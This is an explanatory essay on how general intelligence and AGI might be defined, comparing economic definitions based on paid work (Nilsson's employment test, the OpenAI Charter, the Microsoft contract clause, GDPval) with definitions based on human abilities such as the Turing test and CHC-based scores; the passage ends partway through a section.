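# General intelligence, and whether it can be defined independently of human economic tasks

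## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

General intelligence is the capacity to do well, or to learn to do well, across many different kinds of problem. Psychologists have looked for it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in other animals, and computer scientists hope to build it. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. How close anyone has come to building one depends heavily on the definition. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that AI systems had met some older definitions several years earlier but still lacked faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

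That disagreement is partly about the machines, but much of it is about the phrase "many different kinds of problem", which does not specify the problems or whether they all count equally. One answer is to use the work that people pay for. This is convenient because job titles and wages already exist, so nobody has to invent a list. But it also ties a property of minds to the labour market of one species. A workable definition of general intelligence that does not rely on paid work would need another source for its list of problems.

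### Breadth, level and learning

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody calls it generally intelligent, because it can only do arithmetic. Generality is the breadth of tasks at which a system is competent, which is different from its level, meaning how well it does a given task. Musser describes the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) as the opposite of the calculator, in that they were general but barely articulate.

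Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, think that the phrase "general intelligence" has led people to confuse generality with intelligence. People easily picture a savant who is brilliant at a few things, but rarely a general system that is not very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do many kinds of jobs, but only simple ones.

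Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a grid on this distinction in 2023, with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, the chess computer Deep Blue is listed as a narrow system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Calculator software is in the bottom row, "No AI", so the rows evidently reflect more than performance. According to the definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), generality in this scheme is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some threshold, so raising the threshold makes every system narrower.

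The ability to learn is separate from breadth of skill. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "Kludge AI" that engineers build by combining the best specialised programs of the day into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, as MIRI acknowledges most people are. Adding more programs would give it more breadth, but it still might not be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another, or handle a problem that none of its programs fitted. On MIRI's view, it would not yet have general intelligence.

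In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill from ability, two terms used in psychological testing. *Skill* is how well a system does one particular task, while *ability* is a lasting capacity that explains skill at many tasks, including new ones. When a person plays chess well, onlookers can infer an ability from the skill, because the player must have learned the game. They can't infer the same from a chess program's skill, since the intelligence on display may be that of the programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range.

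Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that an evaluator needs only a system's performance across a wide and changing set of tasks, and that a latent property called intelligence adds nothing to it. This approach depends heavily on the tasks staying new. If developers know the tasks beforehand, then, as Chollet stresses, enough training data or built-in knowledge will produce a high score on every one, and the score becomes a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

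### Scope and weighting

In this report, a *task* is a problem or activity with a way to score how well someone did it. The *scope* of a definition of general intelligence is the set of tasks used to judge whether a system is general, and its *weighting* is how much each task counts towards that judgment.

Dhar and colleagues give the idea a compact form. They take a set of tasks with a probability distribution over it, write $f_M(t)$ for the score between 0 and 1 that system $M$ gets on task $t$, and work out the expected score. For a finite list this is just a weighted average,

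$$V(M)=\sum_t w(t)\,f_M(t),$$

where the weights $w(t)$ add up to 1. The list is the scope and the weights are the weighting. (Dhar and colleagues call the result the "generality" of the system, although a high average can come from level as easily as from breadth.)

Two invented systems show how much the weights matter.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Processing invoices | 0.9 | 0.5 |
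| Finding a way through a maze | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose that 80 per cent of employers' spending on these tasks goes on invoices and 10 per cent on each of the others. Weighted by wages, A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.79, and B gets 0.54. Weighted equally, A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.63. If the maze and the number sequence split the remaining weight equally, A leads only when invoices carry more than about 47 per cent of the weight. A slump in the price of invoice work could therefore put B ahead without any change in either system's abilities.

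Even equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking still depends on which tasks are in scope. If we add a fourth task, checking payslips, and each system does it as well as it does invoices, A leads again on equal weights, by 0.625 to 0.60. Whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide clerical work, and dividing it into more tasks gives it more weight.

Counting the tasks each system passes, instead of averaging its scores, does not help much either, because the ranking depends on the threshold. On the original three tasks, B passes two and A passes one at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.8, A passes one and B passes none. At 0.3, they tie.

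Crossed profiles like these may well be the normal case. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor at long-term planning. Gopnik goes much further and denies that general intelligence exists. Even if it does exist, a table of scores often doesn't settle which system is ahead.

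An average score can also hide the pattern of successes and failures behind it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks of four questions each. The first gets something right on every task and the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general, because it is consistently good on easy questions and drops sharply on harder ones, whereas the first gets every question in one domain wrong, including the easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general only if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and they measure that level separately, as capability. This definition makes breadth clearer, but it still needs a set of tasks to start from, and now a scale of difficulty too.

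### Two kinds of independence

Here, a definition is *independent of the economy* if neither its scope nor its weighting refers to work that people pay for. One test is to imagine that wages change while the systems stay the same. If the result changes, as it does for A and B under the wage weighting, the definition depends on the economy.

A definition is *independent of human interests* if its scope and weighting do not depend on anything that humans do, need or value. This condition is stronger than independence from the economy, because paid work is one of the things that humans do and value. A definition based on the games humans play, for example, could be independent of the economy but would still depend on human interests.

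Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose to measure machines on every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread each game. This measure depends on human taste but not on wages, so a game of Go between friends counts although nobody pays the players. Ying and colleagues decide against a universal distribution over all possible games because most of its weight would fall on games that no human would build or enjoy.

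Their working test depends on commerce more than their definition does. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the Steam marketplace, removed any with fewer than 10,000 reviews or a rating of 4.5 or below, screened the rest for suitability and rebuilt 100 of them. This selection favored popular products, but the definition would be the same in a society where all games were free.

The test also uses humans in its scoring, which is separate from its scope. Ying and colleagues set the median human player's score on each game at 100 and express every machine's score relative to it. This does not by itself make the choice of tasks human, because machines could be compared with people even on tasks that no person has ever cared about.

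None of this counts against the proposal on its own terms. Ying and colleagues say they want to measure human-like general intelligence, and they argue that people design games partly to prepare for the challenges of their world. The measure's dependence on human interests becomes a problem if someone wants to use it to rank minds of every kind.

### How the idea got its name

The idea that breadth distinguishes a mind is much older than computers. In 1637 René Descartes offered two tests for telling a machine from a person. A machine could not arrange words to answer whatever someone said to it, and although it might do many things as well as people or better, it would fail at others. He explained that reason is a "universal instrument" (as translated in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*) available on every occasion, while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for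 each action. Descartes had in mind the occasions that arise in human life.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a wider definition. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as the computational part of the "ability to achieve goals in the world", and allowed that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. This definition does not refer to jobs or to any particular species. Yet McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence, because researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

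The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud. The draft of *Nanotechnology and International Security* uses the term for AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that requires human intelligence. Gubrud cared that such systems could replace human brains, whether in running a mine or planning a battle. So the earliest known definition of AGI was already based on the work people do, and that work was military as much as commercial. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was in the draft.

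Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, came up with the term independently, in 2001 according to that paper and in "2002 or so" according to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and Legg suggested the replacement. Goertzel liked the new term's echo of the *g* factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The word "general" bothered him because no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others. The book's description of AGI, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, includes solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was built. This definition adds learning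 and no longer mentions work.

The term "artificial general intelligence" spread among computer scientists who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described it to Scientific American as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everybody else's work.

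"A variety of complex problems" still doesn't specify which problems count or how much weight each should get. People trying to specify both have drawn on five main sources. The first is paid work, as in the OpenAI Charter's "most economically valuable work". The second is the range of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The third is statistics on test scores, which are used to derive the *g* factor. The fourth is the mathematics of simplicity, which Legg and Marcus Hutter use to define universal intelligence. Their measure adds up a system's expected rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The fifth is the efficiency of learning, on which Chollet bases a definition of intelligence.

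## What does a definition by paid work measure?

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* in AI Magazine. He wanted to replace the best-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing's, with an "employment test". A machine passes Turing's test if people who converse with it can't tell that it is a machine. In the passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reprints, AI programs pass the employment test if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

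Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture at Stanford, showed a sample of 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500 called America's Job Bank. The sample has dishwashers and roofers' helpers in it as well as paralegals, geographers and marriage counsellors. If $a_j$ is 1 when machines can do job $j$ acceptably and 0 when they can't, the score over a list of $N$ jobs is

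$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j .$$

The definition covers paid work, but it gives every listed job equal weight, regardless of what the job pays or how many people do it. Geographers count as much as retail salespeople, although there are far more retail salespeople. A machine that could do 300 of 1,500 listed jobs would score 20 per cent whether those jobs employed a tenth of the workforce or half of it.

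Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and replied that humans do all of those things. Humans do them collectively, but no one person does all 1,500 jobs. MIRI noticed this problem when it suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Probably no single person could pass them all. MIRI answered that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and that a machine with general intelligence would train much faster.

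Nilsson presents automation as a consequence of human-level intelligence. According to the article's abstract, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes at length, human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Nilsson (2010) was similarly careful in a later history of the field, writing that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build such machines. Using the employment test as a definition requires the reverse inference, from automation to intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) interprets Nilsson in this way, as holding that once an AI has made humans obsolete in most practical things, we should take it to have human-level general intelligence.

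That inference is shaky, because 1,500 separate programs, each built for one job, would get a perfect score. They would be a very large version of MIRI's Kludge AI, a bundle of specialised programs that might be unable to handle anything new. Nilsson's abstract instead argues for general-purpose, "educable" systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, and Adams and colleagues adopted this as a pragmatic goal for their own research. But $E$ is the same whether a system learned its jobs or had them built in.

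### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems have to do better than people, whereas Nilsson would have settled for acceptable work, and they have to do so with little supervision, but only for most of the work.

OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Suppose that desk work takes up 40 per cent of an economy's working hours but earns 55 per cent of its wages. A machine that outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else would be an AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours. OpenAI also did not specify which humans the systems have to outperform, and a machine could easily be better than the average accountant but worse than the accountants whom large firms hire.

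This vagueness is forgivable in a mission statement, and the definition appears in the Charter only as an aside in a sentence about benefiting humanity. The vagueness became more serious when money depended on the definition.

### AGI in a contract

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years afterwards, their agreement had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and remarked that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the Charter's wording.

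The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence by profit. According to documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, the threshold would be met once OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

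A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with generality. A narrow product could reach it by selling widely at a high margin, while a free rival that was just as good could keep a general product below it. The figure also came from the investors' terms, so if OpenAI had promised them half as much, the same formula would have set the threshold at $50 billion.

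In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement, as Willison quotes it, contains no new definition of AGI, and in February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

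Two months later the clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft would keep a licence, now non-exclusive, through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Willison took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) focused on OpenAI's new freedom to pursue deals with Microsoft's competitors, such as Amazon.

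A set of calendar dates and a cap on payments replaced the clause, and neither requires anyone to judge a machine's intelligence. That isn't enough to conclude that the clause failed because nobody could define AGI. OpenAI said it wanted the new agreement for flexibility and predictability, and the two companies had many other issues to negotiate.

### When prices move

A more general difficulty affects any definition that weights tasks by what people pay for them. Suppose that an economy spends 100 units on work, and that a machine outperforms people at tasks worth 60 of them. By the Charter's standard, measured in money, this machine is an AGI. Because the machine is cheap to run, the same amount of that work then costs 6 instead of 60. People spend some of the savings on the remaining work, and its value rises from 40 to 54.

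| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the machine does better than people | 60 | 6 |
| All other work | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Machine's share | 60% | 10% |

The machine can do the same things as before, but its share has dropped from 60 per cent to 10, so it is no longer an AGI. This happens because a task's weight is its price times its quantity, divided by total spending, and a successful machine drives down the price of whatever it is good at. The fall in total spending did not cause the drop, since the machine's share would have been even lower, at 6 per cent, if spending on other work had risen to 94 and kept the total at 100.

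Something similar has already happened with much less capable machines. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* reports that agriculture employed 41 per cent of the American workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of automated machinery and other technology. It also says that automation raises the value of the tasks that only workers can supply, which is why the other work grows in the example.

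Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, makes the objection using a longer period of history. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that so few people would work in agriculture, or that many would be management consultants and rheumatologists. Togelius imagines taking a large language model to the distant past with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice, but it couldn't milk cows or bring in the harvest, and an economy of that kind can support only a few advisers. A model that does well when measured by today's wages would therefore do badly if medieval wages were used instead.

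Togelius also concludes that it is "preposterous" to expect any technology to beat people at whatever work they come up with in response to that technology. This prediction doesn't follow from the arithmetic. In *The Future of Work*, Nilsson predicted the opposite, that automation will create new jobs but machines will be able to do many of them too. The historical record favours Togelius, but it covers technologies such as ploughs, looms and spreadsheets, none of which could learn a new trade. If a machine could learn new work as quickly and cheaply as people can, inventing new work would not keep people ahead of it for long. Togelius and Nilsson disagree, roughly, about whether such a machine is possible, and the record of earlier technologies can't settle that.

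A better way to do the arithmetic is to fix the weights at one date, such as 2018. The machine in the example then keeps its 60 per cent however far prices fall afterwards. Statisticians do much the same when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. This makes the verdict stable, but someone has to choose the year, and the choice matters a great deal. With weights from 1900, when farming was a much larger share of paid work, a fleet of farm machines would go a long way towards meeting the definition.

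Another reply is to count what machines could do and ignore whether anyone uses them. Nilsson did this in the 2005 article, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. MIRI quotes his amended test, which is whether "we have the capability to automate" the jobs. This deals with employers who are slow to buy machines and with jobs that vanish before anyone has automated them. It doesn't fix the example above, because the machine's capability never changed there. Prices still determine how much each task counts, even if the machine's score on each task depends only on what it could do. A definition by wages needs both repairs, and even with both it still depends on the economy.

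### Unpaid work, human company and cost

A definition by paid work counts cooking dinner in a restaurant but not cooking the same dinner at home. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Nilsson's test concentrates on conspicuous, paid jobs and leaves out the unpaid and inconspicuous contributions of digital labour. According to the paper, every job has subtle parts that go unnoticed, and these are easily left out when someone divides the job into tasks and calls it automated once software can do enough of them.

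One could include the unpaid work of parents, carers and volunteers by estimating what it would cost to hire someone to do it. But the definition would then cover useful human activity, paid or unpaid, and wages would only determine how much weight each task gets.

Some work has the opposite problem. People pay for it partly because of who does it. José Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter for the OECD, gives the example of handmade delicatessen, where customers value the "human touch" even though machines could do the job. He adds that it may one day be possible to automate most of what physicians do, but that society may still decide against it on ethical grounds. If diners want a person to make their ravioli, their preference prevents any machine from outperforming people at that job, however good its ravioli is.

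A definition by paid work can also measure cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, says high-level machine intelligence is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did a lawyer's work perfectly for $10,000 an hour would not qualify. If electricity and chips then became a thousand times cheaper, it would qualify without having learned any more law. AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes a human-level AI that may be arbitrarily expensive from one that might replace a human, and notes that it is hard to infer how long the delay between them would be.

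The survey also gives some evidence that wording affects experts' answers. Most participants answered the question about tasks, while a smaller group answered a logically similar one about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first group gave an even chance of this within about 45 years, and the second within about 120. The forecasts are from 2017 and are now dated, but a gap of some 75 years between near-equivalent questions suggests that experts think of quite different things when asked about "all tasks" and "all jobs".

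Scale causes similar confusion. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional, but translates a million pages in the time the professional needs for ten, may well take over most of the market. Whether it outperforms the professional depends on whether we compare the quality of their translations or their commercial success. Commercial success is probably the better comparison for studying the translation industry, but the number of pages translated is irrelevant to how well the program understands French.

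### Putting it into practice

MIRI suggested vocational exams, and researchers have since tried something close to them. Mila Staneva, in another OECD chapter, describes 13 example tasks from six occupations, taken from final examinations in German vocational training and from American certification and licensing exams. Examiners have put a lot of work into making such exams valid for people, but Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, notes that the designers of human tests assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A trainee who can answer questions about wiring can presumably also find the fuse box, so an examiner doesn't need to check. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a process, so we may learn little from a machine's human-level abilities about how useful it will be.

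OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models directly on paid work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, chosen because they have high total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts from the same occupation compared the model's version with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83 per cent.

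The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Each project included the client's brief, the files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project had taken a person almost 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

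These launch scores are too old to show what AI can do now, but comparing them is still useful. In the same autumn, the best model came close to parity with professionals on GDPval, while the best agent failed 39 out of 40 freelance projects on another test of economically valuable work. These results are compatible because GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with clear instructions and the relevant documents, while the freelance projects were long and often required several kinds of file that had to fit together. Also, a model that loses half of its comparisons may lose them narrowly, whereas an unusable building plan is worthless to a client. Both tests sample paid work in a reasonable way, so specifying "paid work" leaves most of the score undetermined.

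The weightings differ too. GDPval used wages to select occupations but has the same number of tasks for each, so a small profession counts as much as a large one. The Remote Labor Index has a headline rate that weights every project equally and a separate figure for the dollar value of the completed projects. Its "autoflation" measure is how much cheaper a fixed bundle of projects becomes if AI does the ones it can. This is a fixed basket again, which avoids the moving-price problem for as long as people still care about that bundle.

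None of this covers the dishwashers and roofers' helpers on Nilsson's list. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which has thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, excludes any task that a text-only model could not complete, including anything that required physical action, contact with other people or the production of audio or video. It includes drafting an email, for example, but not sending it. This is a sensible way to study language models, but a high score on the remaining tasks shows competence only at the written part of the economy.

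### What the economic definition is good for

Many people ask about AGI because they want to know whether a machine will take their job or do their company's work for less money. For them, a definition by paid work measures the right thing. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Am I Stronger Yet?) frames the key question about AI as "can it hold down a job?" This question has the advantage that an employer can answer it without first deciding whether the machine really thinks.

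Nilsson had a similar reason for expecting researchers to keep pursuing human-level AI. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers who rejected that goal, had observed that "there is no shortage of humans" and that we already have proven ways of making more. Nilsson replied that humans are expensive, and that people would find it irresistible to employ something cheaper however many humans there were. If people build AGI to get cheaper labour, it seems fair enough to define AGI by whether they have succeeded, though some critics suspect that the definition suits companies that sell labour-saving software.

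The most careful defence of this definition gives up the claim that it describes a property of minds. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, as an outmoded scientific concept that refers to nothing real. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* largely accepts this but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product, like a word processor. Processing words is not a single capability, and people are still paid to write, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed office work enormously without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. An AGI would likewise be a machine that does enough tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

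This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes several of the objections above harmless. Mixing cost and ability together no longer matters, because buyers care about both. The moving-price problem also shrinks, since "word processor" remained a meaningful term after typing became cheap. But nobody thinks word processors share a mental capacity with secretaries, and by the same reasoning a machine that replaced most workers would not share one with them just because it replaced them. An economic term of this kind also doesn't apply to a crow or a three-year-old, because neither does paid work.

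The argument also depends on science at one point. 4gravitons expects a single technology to cover so many tasks because "a decent number of intellectual tasks do seem to come bundled together". If they do, the reason presumably lies either in the tasks or in the minds that perform them, and we can't learn it from a list of wages.

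## Can human ability serve as the standard?

People can do many things that nobody pays them for, such as recognising a friend's voice or following the plot of a film. General intelligence could therefore be defined, without reference to wages, as the ability to do what people can do. The best-known version of this idea, Turing's test, is older than Nilsson's employment test.

### The imitation game

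In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

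Turing's test covers anything an interrogator can bring up in conversation. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move, and he thought the method would suit almost any field of human endeavour. He left bodies out because he didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions". The test has no fixed weighting of abilities, since each interrogator decides what to ask and how suspicious a bad answer is.

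In Turing's example, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong (34,957 plus 70,764 is 105,721, not 105,621). Whether or not Turing intended the error, it would help a machine pass as human, because fast and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A machine can therefore lose the game by being better than people.

Turing saw a version of this problem. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine can play the imitation game well. Passing may be good evidence of intelligence, but a machine could fail either because it is stupid or just because it isn't like us.

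French (1990) made the point with a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers can't agree on what flying is. They decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jets fail the test, and so would bats and hummingbirds.

French accepted that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he objected that an interrogator could always identify a machine that had not lived a human life. The interrogator could ask some people beforehand to rate how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place, then ask both candidates the same questions and pick as the human the one whose answers were closer to theirs. French concluded that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented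 human intelligence".

French also predicted that virtually no computer could pass Turing's test without experiencing the world as people do. This prediction has held up less well. Large language models learn many human associations from text, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted in "Levels of AGI" (2023) that these models already passed some versions of the test. But this doesn't answer French's complaint, because a machine that learns to find "Flugly" cute becomes more like us without obviously getting better at solving problems.

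### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues dropped imitation but still measured performance against people. The rows of their grid run from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, because these systems reached the 50th percentile on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but not on most.

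The separate axis for generality covers non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues want these tasks to have economic, social or artistic value to people. They go beyond economic value because they think the OpenAI Charter's definition may miss parts of intelligence that have no well-defined price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Like Nilsson, they count what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

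After reviewing nine earlier definitions, eight researchers at Google DeepMind set out principles for choosing tasks but did not choose the tasks themselves. They thought a benchmark needed people from many organisations and disciplines, and that testers should keep adding to it. They also did not settle what share of the tasks a system must pass. The grid requires a given level on "most" tasks, but in discussing testing the researchers expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. On a list of 1,000 tasks, a system could fail 499 under the first reading and perhaps 50 under the second. The grid is a good way to report results once someone has settled these questions, but it doesn't yet determine which systems are general.

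It also has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) reply in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that policymakers need to know the degree to forecast a system's impact. They propose six levels of generality.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
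| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

This is an improvement, because a car that plans routes, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules seems more general than a Go program, yet the grid would count both as narrow. But only the lower levels are defined without reference to people. They depend on how different the tasks are from one another, while the top two depend on how much of human cognition the agent covers. An alien with a hundred unrelated skills, none of them human, could not rise above G.3.

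### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors base their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on test scores. Most of the main intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals follow the model, explicitly or implicitly. Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, helped develop it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the 16 broad ones in McGrew's version and built their ten from the rest.

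Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, and a score of 100 means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
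| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these totals are out of date, but the profile is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone the user had introduced the day before. A person with such a severe memory deficit would probably need medical care.

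The psychological research supports the choice of abilities much better than it supports their weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the ten abilities equal weight "to prioritize breadth", and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Within the abilities, planning carries one mark, the same as keeping a musical beat, while inductive reasoning carries four. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives half of the total to sensory and motor ability, so a machine with no body can't score more than 50 per cent, however well it reasons. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out touch and movement in order to measure the mind and not its sensors.

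How the list is divided also matters, as it did with invoices and payslips. McGrew's list has one ability for long-term storage and retrieval, but the new list has two, so long-term memory carries a fifth of the marks. If we merge the two, average GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 out of 10, and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, its total rises from 57 per cent to 61.

Adding up the marks is only one way to combine them, and it can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, yet a machine with no long-term memory storage could score 90 on their scale. They warn about this case and recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a measure based on coherence. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would make weaknesses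 count for more, but GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total to zero. GPT-4 would also get zero, so the measure would miss all of the progress between them.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the total. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, starts with eight faculties they regard as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It then adds two that combine several of these, problem solving and social cognition, to make ten.

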